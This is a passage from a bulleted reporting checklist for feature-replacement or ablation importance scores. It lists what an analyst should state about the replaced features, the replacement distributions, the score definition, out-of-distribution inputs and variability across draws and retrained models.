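- whether the score describes one fitted model, a training procedure or the process behind the data
- which features or activations the analyst replaced, and whether she replaced them singly or in groups
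- the constant she inserted or the distribution she drew from, with the reference data and the full conditioning set
- how she estimated any conditional distribution, and how she checked the draws
- whether the score measures a change in output or in loss, as a difference or a ratio, and whether she averaged the outputs before or after computing the change
- how many of the altered inputs fell outside the region she cares about, and how much of the score came from them
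- how much the score varied over random draws, test samples and, for claims about a training procedure, retrained models (Burk and colleagues' software warns users who base a significance test on fewer than 10 resampled training sets)
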